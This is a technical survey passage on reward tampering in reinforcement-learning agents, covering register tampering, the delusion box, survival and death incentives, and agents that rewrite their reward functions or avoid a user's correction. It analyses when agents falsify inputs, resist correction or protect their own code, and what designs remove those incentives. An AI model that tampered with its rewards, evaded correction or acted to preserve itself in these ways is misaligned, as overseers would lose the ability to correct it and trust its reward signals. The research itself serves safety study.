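The agent cannot get more than 0.75 without reaching the goal, however often it presses the reset. On each of the 200 layouts that Metoyer sampled, an agent could get at least 1.46 by pressing the reset once or twice and also reaching the goal. So if the agent can see the whole layout, every optimal policy completes the task, though it may also tamper along the way. Lemma 1 does not apply because it requires a manipulating action that gives the maximum reward on every step.

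A short horizon rules out tampering that takes long to prepare. In general, an undiscounted robot tampers if $T > k/(1-r)$, where $r$ is the reward per step from honest work. Designers could shorten the horizon, but that also rules out honest plans whose reward comes late. With $\gamma = 0$, the robot would never spend time opening its casing or recharging its battery. If tampering raises reward immediately, as in Lemma 1, even the shortest horizon does not prevent it.

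Penalties and risks can also change the result. If each press of $a_w$ carried a penalty of more than 0.4, honest work would earn the robot more reward, provided that the agent could not erase the penalty too. Metoyer subtracted the penalty from the task reward, which the reset could not change. On a small grid that Metoyer solved exactly, tampering gained so little that the optimal policy stopped doing it at a penalty of about 0.01 or 0.04 per press, depending on how fast the needs grew.

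For risk, suppose the robot can fix its register immediately, but on every later step there is a chance $h$ that its owners notice and cut its reward to zero for ever. Its expected return is $1/(1-\gamma(1-h))$, and tampering pays only if

$$h < \frac{2(1-\gamma)}{3\gamma}$$

Deterring the robot takes a 7.4% chance of discovery per step at $\gamma = 0.9$, but only 0.7% at $\gamma = 0.99$. A far-sighted agent will spend longer preparing to tamper, but it also has more to lose from a risk that recurs at every step.

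So far the robot has known what tampering would do. In Everitt and Hutter's 2016 model, the function that corrupts the reward is part of the state. The agent chooses its action by predicting the resulting state and observed reward, and it tampers if it predicts that a corrupted state will give full reward. An agent that doesn't predict this has no reason to tamper, even if tampering would greatly increase its reward.

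The agent doesn't need to be certain, though. Suppose the robot gives probability $b$ to the idea that fixing the register will work, and can return to honest work if it fails. The attempt is worth making when

$$\gamma^k\,(0.6 + 0.4b) > 0.6$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $k = 4$, any $b$ above about 6% is enough. The threshold is this low because the gain from a successful attempt lasts forever, whereas a failed attempt loses only a few steps' reward.

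The last premise is that the agent actually optimises. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and $k = 4$, honest work earns 91% of the best possible observed return, so a policy that scores very well may still be honest. The online post *towards deconfusing wireheading and reward maximization* argues that, once the reward process is inside the environment, the highest-scoring policies bypass the reward function or tamper with its sensors. It also argues that whether training finds these policies depends on how powerful the learning algorithm is, how easily a policy can tamper, and which policies the algorithm tends to find first.

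One commenter objected that an algorithm can reinforce only what the agent has done, so an agent that never tampers is never reinforced for tampering. Someone replied that not every algorithm works by making small changes to the current policy, and that one with a good model of the world could search for high-scoring policies the agent has never tried. The objection seems right for simple methods that learn only from the agent's own actions, but it applies less as algorithms do more planning. Another commenter suspected that the best policy might be uncomputable, since an embedded optimiser would have to model itself. That difficulty does not arise in the smallest model, because only the register is in the environment and the learning algorithm is outside it.

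Falling short of the optimum does not always make an agent safer. Metoyer trained agents on the key-and-door task with PPO, a standard learning algorithm. Without the reset action, 71 of 80 training runs learned the task. With it, only 2 of 80 did, although every optimal policy still reaches the goal. The agents instead kept their needs low and collected a return of about 0.7, less than half of what was available. In one of the settings, all 20 runs learned the task when each press carried a penalty of 0.1, but only 3 did when the penalty was 0.01. These results come from one algorithm on small simulated tasks, but they show that an agent can learn to keep its needs low instead of doing the task, even when doing the task would earn a higher return.

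### Which states count as tampering

The description of the robot example labels one variable as the register and specifies what it should contain. A decision process includes neither the label nor the specification. Without them, the example consists of a starting state, an action that gives a reward of 0.6 and leaves the agent in that state, and another action that leads through $k$ unrewarded steps to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever.

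That describes both a robot that opens its casing and fixes the value in its register, and a robot that spends $k$ steps travelling to a busier floor, where it delivers a can on every step. The transition probabilities, rewards and optimal policy are the same in both cases, so no calculation from $p(s', r \mid s, a)$ can distinguish them, even though the owners would be pleased only with the second robot.

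Everitt and colleagues likewise conclude that reward-function tampering cannot be determined from a standard decision process alone. Someone also has to specify which part of the environment is the reward function, and under what conditions the designers expect it to match the one they intended.

Africa and Ting's formal definition of a task-focused action does not get around this, because its result depends on what the state includes. The definition requires the action to affect the observation only by changing the state. If the register is part of the state, as in the construction above, writing to the register meets that requirement. The manipulating action then counts as task-focused and earns 1, so the lemma's second assumption is false. To apply the lemma, a theorist has to leave the register out of the state, and in doing so has already labeled the register as part of the reward process.

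The placement of the label is somewhat flexible. An agent could raise its reward by changing the reward function, overwriting the register or making a transistor misfire. *towards deconfusing wireheading and reward maximization* lists these options and argues that an embedded agent has no well-defined reward channel, only physical facts that its policy may bring about. Kumar and colleagues also concede that tampering is "tricky to define precisely", even though people have clear intuitions about particular cases.

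The smallest model can identify tampering only if we add a label marking which variable is the register and a rule giving the value the register should hold in each state. A state counts as tampered when the agent's own actions have made the register's contents differ from that value.

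## Agents that can falsify their own inputs

An agent can raise its reward without accessing the reward register by falsifying the data that its reward function reads. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) worked out what four kinds of ideal agent would do with complete control over their own inputs. Three of the four have no reward, and two of those three still falsify their inputs.

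### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau divide the environment into two parts. The inner environment is the world the designers care about. Between it and the agent's senses is the delusion box, which runs a program on every observation before the agent receives it:

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

Here $o^e_t$ is what the inner environment returned at step $t$, $d_t$ is the program, and $o_t$ is what the agent observes. The agent writes the program as part of each action, which consists of $d_t$ and an ordinary action in the inner environment. The box starts with a program that changes nothing, and the agent can replace it with one that shows a full bin of cans, a blank screen or a reward of 1. The agent doesn't know at first that its actions have two parts, so it has to discover the box by exploring.

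In Everitt and Hutter's 2016 model, the function that corrupts the reward is a version of the delusion box that acts only on the reward.

Ring and Orseau's four agents share a design based on AIXI. Each picks the action with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number assigned to each possible history. The agents differ only in how they calculate utility and how they weight future steps.

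For the reward-seeking agent, utility is the latest reward, which lies between 0 and 1, and a fixed number of future steps count equally. Let $P$ be the probability the agent gives to the box existing, and let $r$ be the average reward it expects in a world with a box if it leaves the box alone. If the box exists, the agent can program it to output a reward of 1 on every step, so using the box is worth at least $P$ per step. Leaving it alone is worth $r$ if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't. The agent therefore uses the box no later than when

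$$P > P r + (1-P), \quad\text{that is,}\quad P > \frac{1}{2-r}$$

An agent with $r = 0.5$ uses the box by the time $P$ exceeds 2/3. With $r = 0.9$, the bound is 10/11, or about 91%. As $r$ approaches 1, the bound does too, because the agent has less to gain from the box, just as a chess agent that wins every game gains nothing from a falsified sensor.

These figures are upper limits, because the derivation makes two assumptions that favour honest work: an agent without a box would earn a perfect reward, and trying to use a box that isn't there would earn nothing. If honest work earned $r$ whether or not the box existed, the bound would fall to $P > r$. An agent that could go back to honest work after a failed attempt would need even less confidence, as the robot did when it considered fixing its register.

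The argument assumes that exploration has already raised $P$ high enough. Hibbard (2011) points out in *Model-based Utility Functions* that the argument works for any way of assigning probabilities to histories, so it does not depend on AIXI's preference for short programs.

### Goals, predictions and knowledge

The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the value. Suppose reaching the goal takes $l$ steps, and the agent assigns probability $P$ to the box being able to display success after $n$ steps. Using the box is then worth at least $P \cdot 2^{-n}$ and honest work at most $2^{-l}$, so the agent uses the box once $P > 2^{\,n-l}$, if not sooner. For a goal that takes 10 steps to reach and 3 to fake, a probability of 1% is enough. If faking the goal takes as long as reaching it, the bound is 1, which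 $P$ cannot exceed, so the argument doesn't show that the agent will use the box.

The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation. Each mistake eliminates at least half the weight of the environments it still considers possible, so it needs about $\log_2(1/\rho)$ mistakes to identify an environment with prior weight $\rho$. Finding out that there is a box takes far fewer mistakes than learning the whole world behind it. For example, if environments with a box had a total weight of $2^{-10}$ and the true environment had a weight of $2^{-1000}$, the agent would need about 10 mistakes to discover the box and about 1,000 to identify the true environment. Once the agent thinks it more likely than not that there is a box, it programs the box to output something predictable, such as a screen that never changes.

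The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many environments as it can by a set future time. Its utility is $-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the total prior weight of the environments consistent with its history $h$. The agent learns nothing about the inner environment behind the box from observations that it programmed the box to produce. If it uses the box all the time, every environment that contains a box stays possible, and $\rho(h)$ cannot fall below their total weight. Observations from the inner environment can lower $\rho(h)$ towards the weight of the true environment alone, so the agent avoids constant use of the box. Ring and Orseau argue this for an optimal agent that already knows which environment it is in, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

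*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a later treatment, adds the assumption that programs in the box cannot generate random observations. If they could, a stream of coin flips would make the agent's history very improbable, and $-\rho(h)$ would count that improbability as knowledge. The software demonstration *AIXIjs* shows the same problem without a box. In it, a tile that emits random observations sits next to the agent's starting position. Two agents that seek improbable observations watched the tile incessantly and stopped exploring. A third, which seeks changes in its own beliefs, ignored the noise because it did not change those beliefs.

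*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls these two types entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents, and notes that the two are the same when every possible environment is deterministic. Ring and Orseau model environments as deterministic programs, so their argument holds in that setting. In a noisy world, a designer would need the information-seeking version.

Replacing the reward with a goal or with correct predictions therefore doesn't remove the incentive to falsify inputs. The three agents that use the box all have utilities that depend on their inputs, regardless of what produced them. Ring and Orseau describe such agents as "not inherently interested in the environment, but only in some inner value". The knowledge-seeking agent's utility is also calculated from its history, but that history includes its actions, including the programs it sent to the box, so forging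 observations gives it no new information.

The three agents differ in how much they lose by using the box. The reward-seeking agent changes only its reward and still sees everything else, so Ring and Orseau consider it better off than a human drug user, who may lose the ability to reason. The other two have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see their environment. Everitt and colleagues infer that an agent designed to share a camera with its reward function has some reason to keep the picture accurate, because it needs the information. Giving the reward function a separate camera removes this reason, since the agent can cover that camera and still see through its own.

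### When the environment can rewrite the agent

So far, using the box has carried no risk for the agent. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau store the agent's code in the inner environment, where other things can read and change it. An infinitely fast computer outside the environment still runs the code. Each action now includes the agent's proposed next code, and each observation includes the code the environment returns.

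A survival agent, defined for comparison, has a utility of 1 while its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. Such an agent can become very cautious. Suppose that whenever the agent takes a certain action, the environment deletes its code for one step and then restores it. Once the agent gives this pattern enough weight, it will never take the action again, so it won't find out if the action later becomes harmless.

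Ring and Orseau argue that the optimal reward-seeking agent with a delusion box makes exactly the same choices as the optimal survival agent. They argue it for a special case with three conditions:

- The code can be only the original or a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and makes the box output 0.
- The agent's other observations have room for everything the inner environment returns, including the true reward, so falsifying the reward costs it no information.
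- The agent already knows its environment.

While the original code runs, an optimal agent programs the box to output a reward of 1. When the simpleton runs, the reward is 0. This matches the survival agent's utility, which is 1 exactly when the code is the original, so the two agents make the same choices if they have the same horizon. For the can-collecting robot, cans would no longer matter, and the office would matter only because something in it might change the robot's code.

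The first condition matters because if the replacement code let true rewards through, the robot could still earn rewards after losing its original code. It would then have a reason to leave the office in a state that produced high rewards, and its utility would no longer match the survival agent's.

Ring and Orseau suggest that real reward-seeking agents with access to a delusion box could behave like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances". They call their results "statements" and "arguments" because most are less rigorous than theorems and proofs, and Hibbard agrees that the arguments about the box are not complete proofs. The general claim is plausible for an agent that has secured the maximum reward and can lose it only by being changed, but it extrapolates from a case with two possible programs.

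The other agents face harder choices. A goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box. It might also pursue its goal without the box if that were not too dangerous. A prediction-seeking agent needs information about the world to survive, but looking at the world leads to prediction errors. The knowledge-seeking agent also has to protect its code, which it needs to choose informative actions. Ring and Orseau argue that this agent does not reduce to a survival agent, because keeping its code intact does not guarantee that it will learn anything.

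Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Hibbard objects that the agent's utility function is too specialized, because designers want agents that can do a variety of tasks. For example, a knowledge-seeking robot meant to collect cans in an office would study the office instead, and would collect cans only when doing so taught it something.

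Two later papers put more of the agent into the environment. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) defines a measure of intelligence for an agent that the environment itself runs, within limits of time and space. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), the environment can also alter the agent's memory, and in some of these environments only random behaviour can be optimal.

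### Death and the zero point of the reward

Whether a reward-seeking agent tries to survive also depends on which numbers the designer uses for rewards. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) found this for AIXI in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Some of the programs that AIXI treats as possible environments stop producing output, and no algorithm can exclude them all in advance, so AIXI's probabilities for its next observation can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, which means receiving no more observations and taking no more actions.

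An agent provably values this kind of death exactly as it would value being stuck forever in a state with a reward of 0, because rewards that never arrive add nothing to the sum. If all rewards are zero or more, an agent that knows its environment avoids an action that is certain to kill it immediately, provided that some other action has a positive value. If all rewards are negative, such an agent takes a fatal action whenever one is available.

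Moving every reward up or down by the same amount normally leaves the ranking of policies unchanged in a task that never ends. Here it can reverse the agent's preference, because the value of death stays at 0. For a robot that earns 0.6 per step from honest work, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the values are:

| Range of rewards | Honest work forever | Maximum reward forever, using the box | Immediate death |
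|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 6 | **10** | 0 |
| −1 to 0 | −4 | **0** | **0** |
| −2 to −1 | −14 | −10 | **0** |

Martin and colleagues found that moving the rewards to the range −1 to 0 makes death better than work for a robot without a box. A robot with a box can hold its reward at 0 for ever, which is worth exactly as much as death, so the same shift produces a tie. The proof that an agent seeks death doesn't cover this case because it requires rewards strictly below 0. Shifting the rewards down again makes death the better option.

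The survival argument has the same weakness in Ring and Orseau's own model. The simpleton makes the box output 0, which is the worst possible reward when rewards range from 0 to 1. If rewards range from −1 to 0 and the simpleton still makes the box output 0, the agent gets the best possible reward whether or not its code survives. If the simpleton makes the box output −1 instead, the agent again has a reason to protect its code. A reward-seeking agent with a delusion box therefore acts like a survival agent only if losing its code leads to a lower reward than the box can give.

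Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device. An agent that preferred death would destroy itself once it was capable of doing so, instead of improving itself further. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous. Judging by the table, the device may also fail if rewards range from −1 to 0 and the agent finds a way to falsify its inputs before it finds a way to destroy itself. It could then set its reward to 0 and would have no remaining reason to die.

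Their results for learning agents also raise doubts about Ring and Orseau's suggestion that a learning agent would behave like the optimal one. AIXI can never observe its own death, so it treats each risk it survives as evidence of safety. If the true chance of death is 10% on every step, then each time the agent survives, the weight it gives the true environment falls by 10% relative to the weight it gives an otherwise identical safe one. After 20 steps, this relative weight is about 12% of what it was.

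In the long run, AIXI's estimate of the danger on the path it is taking goes to zero, whatever the true risk. It may still believe that jumping off a cliff would kill it if it has never jumped. So a learning agent could eventually take risks that an optimal survival agent would avoid. The comparison with Ring and Orseau's agent is not exact, because their agent can observe changes to its code and may get the original code back.

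Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, question whether the shortfall means death, because they know of no strong argument that it matches an agent's chance of dying. It could equally mean that some hypotheses stop making predictions and leave the agent ignorant of what comes next. They study a pessimistic rule for this case, under which the agent assumes the worst possible continuation.

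Under the pessimistic rule, shifting the rewards does not reverse the robot's preference for honest work. With rewards from 0 to 1, the worst continuation is 0 forever, so the values are the same as if the agent had died. With rewards from −1 to 0, the worst continuation is −1 forever. At $\gamma = 0.9$ that is worth −10, so the robot still prefers honest work, which is worth −4.

The choice of interpretation can also make an agent bolder. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1, and a risky one gives 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, and so on. If termination means death, always taking the safe action is worth 1 and always taking the risky one 2/3. Under the pessimistic rule, the risky policy is worth 4/3, because the lowest reward in this environment is 1 and the agent counts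 on receiving at least that after its predictions run out. Wyeth and Hutter add that ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism, so they leave open which rule is right.

### Utility defined on a model of the world

Hibbard's remedy is to stop calculating utility directly from observations. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, and then calculates utility from the state of the world according to that model. Let $q$ be the most probable model given the history $h$, and let $z$ be a possible sequence of the model's hidden states. The utility of the history is

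$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\; u_q(h, z)$$

which averages over what may really have happened.

Suppose the robot's utility is the probability it assigns to there being a can in the bin, currently 10%. If it programs the delusion box to show a full bin, its history includes that action, and its model predicts the same picture whether the bin is full or empty. By Bayes' rule, the picture is no evidence either way, so the probability stays at 10% and the robot gains nothing. If the robot leaves the box alone and sees a real can drop into the bin, the probability might rise to 95%. This is why Hibbard insists that utility must depend on actions as well as observations.

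Hibbard reached the idea by introspection. Hibbard could not see or hear the dogs, but was confident that they were resting in the kitchen and cared about how they were doing. A film on television changes what viewers see, but it does not change their beliefs about the real world if they know it is a film.

The remedy requires the designer to describe what matters before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard suggests giving the agent specifications, such as text or images, that it can match to structures in the model once it has learned it. A person might be specified by name, address and photographs. If nothing in the model matches, the agent fails or has to keep searching. A designer who knows nothing about the environment cannot define such a utility at all. Hibbard also proposes a separate training utility to make the agent learn its model before the final utility takes over. He supports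 the remedy with two simple examples and says that they are not a proof for any broad class of agents.

The model also has to be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) answers that agents with inaccurate models will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair. This is a good answer for models that predict badly, but it doesn't cover a model that predicts well but has the specification matched to the wrong part. If the robot matched "a full bin" to the picture of a full bin, it could navigate the office perfectly and still use the delusion box.

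### Rewards based on history or belief

Everitt and colleagues specify more exactly what such remedies need. They represent the relationship between the task and the observation as a variable that the agent may be able to change. Some changes are legitimate, such as when a robot turns its head and sees different things. The agent tampers if it pushes the relationship outside the range the designers intended.

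In one example, an agent on a grid is meant to push diamonds into a goal area, and its reward is the number of diamonds it sees there. It can see only four squares. It can add a fake diamond to its view by visiting a special square. The fake then moves with the agent, like a picture taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the highest observed reward by filling its view with fakes and then going to the goal area. Adding a fifth fake removes them all, so the agent can restore its sight.

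A reward function that depends on the agent's whole history can prevent this. If some deterministic policy reliably does the task, there is a reward function that gives reward only as long as the agent has followed that policy. On the grid, it would reward an agent that goes one step up, then to the right, and then stops. But a designer who knew the right policy could program it directly. A useful reward function would have to detect success however the agent achieved it, which is difficult when the agent can influence the evidence. In an unknown or random environment, the observations must also carry some information about the task, or no policy could do it reliably.

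Belief-based rewards develop Hibbard's idea. An agent that plans with a predictive model usually keeps a belief state, a summary of its history that it uses to predict future observations. A belief-based reward function takes this summary as input instead of the latest observation. Because the belief state is computed from the history, a history-based reward could in principle express any task that a belief-based one can. The belief state has the advantage of being shorter than the history while containing everything the agent uses to plan.

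However, it may not contain what the designer needs. If training rewards a model only for predicting observations, tracking the diamonds improves its predictions only if some possible future observation would reveal where they are. The grid meets this condition because the agent sees accurately at first and can clear its view later. An agent that had permanently covered its camera might have no use for beliefs about the real diamonds.

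If reward is computed from the agent's beliefs instead of from the camera's images, the code that reads those beliefs must also interpret them correctly. If it mistakes some belief states for success, the agent can earn reward by getting into those states, even if nothing has tampered with the model.

A correct way of reading a model's internal representation can become wrong if the model changes. Suppose a model uses the pair (0.9, 0.1) to represent 90% confidence that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. After more training, it might represent the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still used the old encoding would then encourage the opposite behaviour, even though the world had not changed.

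An agent that foresees this may try to prevent changes to its predictive model, including those from useful training, so that its future actions keep serving its present objective. Everitt and colleagues show that a different planning rule removes this incentive. Under that rule, the agent evaluates every future step with its current model, and plans as if it would also use that model to choose its later actions. It then gains nothing by influencing how the model changes, provided that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions and the reward function stays fixed. If the agent can replace its reward function, it does not need to falsify that function's inputs, and a history-based reward function cannot penalise the agent after being replaced.

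## Agents that can rewrite their reward function

An agent that edits its reward function changes its own goal, so its designer has to decide whether the agent should evaluate an edit by the old function or the new one. If it uses the new one, it will choose a function that always returns the maximum reward, but if it uses the old one, it can foresee that such an edit would make it stop doing the task.

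### What a causal diagram can rule out

Everitt and colleagues study edits to the reward function with causal influence diagrams, which show what depends on what in a decision problem. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. A solid arrow from X to Y means X may affect Y. A dotted arrow from X to a decision means the agent knows X when it decides.

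In an ordinary decision process, the action $A_1$ affects the next state $S_2$, which determines the reward $R_2$. If the reward function can change, the diagram needs a variable $\theta_2$ for the function in force at step 2, and the action can reach the reward by two routes:

$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2 \qquad\qquad A_1 \to \theta_2 \to R_2$$

The designers want the agent to use only the route through $S_2$.

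An agent can gain by changing a variable only if the variable lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to one of its rewards. If every path from the variable to a reward runs through the agent's later decisions, the agent can use the variable only as information. Its only reason to influence the variable is then to make it more informative, as when a robot wipes its camera lens.

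A diagram can rule out an incentive in this way, but it can't prove that one exists, because an arrow from X to Y means only that Y *may* depend on X. For example, the path through $\theta_2$ stays in the diagram even if the reward function already gives the maximum in every state. Anyone who finds a path therefore has to check the actual probabilities and rewards. The absence of a path rules out an incentive if the diagram is right, but each missing arrow is an assumption about the world that the designer has to justify.

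### Rocks and diamonds

The model has two reward functions. The intended function $\theta_*$ scores the task correctly, and the implemented function $\theta_t$ is the program that runs at step $t$. The observed and true rewards are

$$R_t = R(S_t;\theta_t) \qquad\qquad R^*_t = R(S_t;\theta_*)$$

The implemented reward function changes from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$ with probability $P(\theta_{t+1} \mid \theta_t, \theta_*, S_t, A_t)$. These changes include both the user's corrections and the agent's interference. The agent's influence on the function counts as tampering if it breaks one of the conditions under which the designers expect the implemented function to match the intended one.

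The running example is a five-by-five grid with two rocks, one diamond and a goal area. The agent pushes objects by walking into them, and at each step it receives

$$R_t = \theta^{\text{diamond}}_t \times (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \theta^{\text{rock}}_t \times (\text{rocks in goal area})$$

Each parameter is either +1 or −1 and has its own square on the grid. Standing on that square flips the parameter. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the intended values are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The program starts with these signs reversed. If the agent steps on the user's square, both parameters take their intended values.

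The user's square is directly below the agent's starting point, and there is a wall to the right, so the agent has to detour left to avoid the user. The designers require that the agent not walk around the user or visit the parameter squares.

A standard agent maximises the observed reward, whichever function produces it. If it accepts the user's correction and delivers the diamond, it gets 1 per step once the diamond is in place. If it avoids the user and delivers the two rocks, it gets 2 per step. In a long enough episode, its best plan is to set both parameters to +1 and deliver all three objects, for 3 per step. It can set the parameters this way by avoiding the user and flipping the diamond parameter, or by accepting the correction and then flipping the rock parameter back. The true reward is then −1 per step, because the diamond is worth 1 and each rock is worth −1.

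### Scoring plans with the current function

The remedy changes one subscript. At step $k$, the standard agent maximises the sum on the left, and an agent that uses current-reward-function optimisation maximises the sum on the right:

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\theta_t) \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\theta_k)$$

Here $m$ is the last step. The agent predicts which states a plan would lead to and scores them with the current reward function, $\theta_k$. Its action at step $k$ cannot affect $\theta_k$, which is already set when the agent chooses. On the grid, the initial reward function gives 2 − 1 = 1 per step for collecting everything and 2 for collecting only the rocks, so the agent no longer gains by setting both parameters to +1.

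Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, tested this on an earlier version of the grid. The program rewarded diamonds from the start, and the agent could change the rule by pushing a word, as in the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. A standard agent quickly learned to push the word and collect rocks, which were more numerous. The agent that used the current reward function did not tamper. It got less observed reward than the standard agent but was much better at collecting diamonds.

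That agent learned one value function for rocks and another for diamonds, and maximised whichever one the current rule selected. It needed access to the rule because it could not infer from past rewards how the current rule would score a future state.

The initial function was correct in that experiment. When the initial function is wrong, as on the later grid, the result depends on how the agent plans for changes to the function. An agent whose function changes can be time-inconsistent, meaning its later actions undo its earlier ones. For example, it may push rocks into the goal area and then push them out again after the function is corrected.

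A "TI-considering" agent, where TI stands for time-inconsistency, predicts that its later actions will serve whatever function is then in force. It works backwards from the last step. Let $\pi^*_{k+1:m}$ be the choices it expects to make later, each of them optimal for the function at that step. It then values an action at step $k$ as

$$Q(s_k,\theta_k,a_k) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,\sum_{i=k+1}^{m} R(S_i;\theta_k) \,\Bigm|\, s_k,\theta_k,a_k,\pi^*_{k+1:m}\Bigr]$$

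The agent will deliver two rocks if it avoids the user, which the initial reward function scores at 2 per step, or the diamond if it accepts the correction, which the same function scores at −1. By that function, accepting the correction loses 3 points per step, while the detour to avoid the user loses about 4 points in total because it delays the rocks by two steps. Unless the episode is very short, the agent avoids the user and keeps the wrong reward function.

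A "TI-ignoring" agent plans as if all its later actions will serve the present function:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,\sum_{i=k+1}^{m} R(S_i;\theta_k) \,\Bigm|\, s_k,\pi\Bigr]$$

The agent takes the first action of this plan and then plans again with whatever reward function it has at the next step, so it never has to predict how the function will change. On the grid, it heads for the rocks by the shortest route, which crosses the user's square. The user corrects the function, and the agent fetches the diamond instead.

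| Agent | Final parameters (rock, diamond) | In the goal area | Observed reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +1, +1 | 2 rocks, 1 diamond | 3 | −1 |
| TI-considering | +1, −1 | 2 rocks | 2 | −2 |
| TI-ignoring | −1, +1 | 1 diamond | 1 | 1 |

Because the initial function is wrong, the agent that protects it does even worse by the user's standard than the one that rewrites it.

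The TI-ignoring agent does well partly because of the layout, since it neither avoids nor seeks correction. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would collect rocks and never receive the correction. If a parameter square lay on its shortest route, the agent would step on it. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

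Another way to make an agent indifferent to a change is to compensate it. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a one-off reward when the reward function changes, equal to the expected future reward under the old function minus that under the new one. If the rocks would have earned 100 points over the rest of the episode and the diamond will earn 50, the agent receives another 50 for the switch. It then has no reason to resist the change or to bring it about. But it also has no reason to preserve the compensation rule, since deleting the rule would not change its expected reward.

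### Three assumptions and how they fail

The results for agents that score plans with their current reward function depend on three assumptions, each corresponding to arrows missing from the diagram.

- **Private:** the implemented function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if others can read the agent's program. The agent might then rewrite its function to convince them that it will cooperate.
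- **Uninformative:** the function gives no information about how the state will change, so $P(S_{t+1} \mid S_t,A_t,\theta_{1:t}) = P(S_{t+1} \mid S_t,A_t)$. This fails if the user's reactions to a change reveal something useful. A TI-considering agent might then alter its function to see what the user does.
- **State-based:** the score for a future step depends on the state at that step and not on the function then in force. This would fail on the grid if the program gave a large bonus whenever both parameters were +1. The current function would then favour flipping the diamond parameter.

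Under all three assumptions, a TI-considering agent's only possible incentive concerning its reward function is to preserve it. A TI-ignoring agent has no incentive to influence its reward function. This second result needs only the private and state-based assumptions, because the agent plans as if it will never observe later reward functions. Everitt and colleagues accept that the assumptions may not fully hold in many settings and recommend judging case by case how far each one fails.

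### From the Gödel machine to theorems about self-modification

The idea of judging an edit by the old function goes back at least to *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003). A Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that rewriting now has higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is. It can even replace its utility function if it proves that the new one is better by the old one's standard.

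This rule does not protect the rewards that the machine receives as input. In Schmidhuber's typical example, utility is the expected sum of those rewards, and a sample axiom assumes that only external inputs can change the bits that encode them. Schmidhuber notes that a task may reward a machine for activating its pleasure centre as rapidly as possible. The machine may then delete most of its software, including the part that searches for proofs.

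In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed the observation-utility maximiser. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain the idea with a box that issues rewards. An agent whose goal is high output from the box has a reason to hack it. If the agent instead uses the box to score the predicted outcomes of its plans, the box gives a poor score to any plan to hack it. Dewey also suggested that an agent could treat the true utility function as unknown and learn about it. Everitt and Hutter describe this as an attempt to combine the flexibility of reinforcement learning with goals about the state of the world.

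Orseau and Ring modelled agents that could replace their own code in the same year. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, built on that work. In their model, each action includes a choice of the agent's next utility function or its next policy. They compare three kinds of agent:

| Agent | Function that scores the future | Policy it expects to follow later | Result |
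|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one in force at each later step | The present one | Sets its utility to the maximum |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | Is indifferent to changes, so may damage itself |
| Realistic | The present one | Whatever it has changed to | Makes only harmless changes |

If utility ranges from 0 to 1, a hedonistic agent can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. It then gets the highest possible value whatever it does in the world.

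The proof for the realistic agent is by contradiction. Suppose the agent switched to a policy that acted worse, by its original utility function, after some possible observation. Keeping its original optimal policy would have had a higher expected value, so the switch could not have been optimal. Hibbard had shown that some optimal policy leaves itself unchanged, while this theorem shows that every optimal policy makes only harmless changes. The theorem covers only the course the agent actually takes, so its later policies may still act badly in situations it never reaches.

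The theorem also covers only changes to the agent itself. A realistic chess agent would not replace its utility function with a constant, because its future self would then play badly. But it might still alter the chess program to report wins.

The realistic agent corresponds to the TI-considering one and resists correction in the same way. If its utility function changes as it learns, it may turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn. It may also stop exploring if exploration lowers its expected utility. The ignorant agent corresponds to the TI-ignoring one. Its indifference is a fault in the 2016 paper, because the agent might wreck its own code, but an advantage in the later work, because it lets the user correct the agent. A designer who wants an agent to accept correction needs another way to protect it from accidental damage.

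### Q-learning and Sarsa

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) found a similar division among common learning algorithms. In their model, a policy selects an action, but something, such as a supervisor who interrupts the agent, may change the action before it takes effect.

Q-learning and Sarsa both update an estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards the immediate reward plus a discounted value for the next state. They differ in how they calculate that value:

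- **Q-learning** uses $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, the value of the best action, whether or not the agent will be able to take it.
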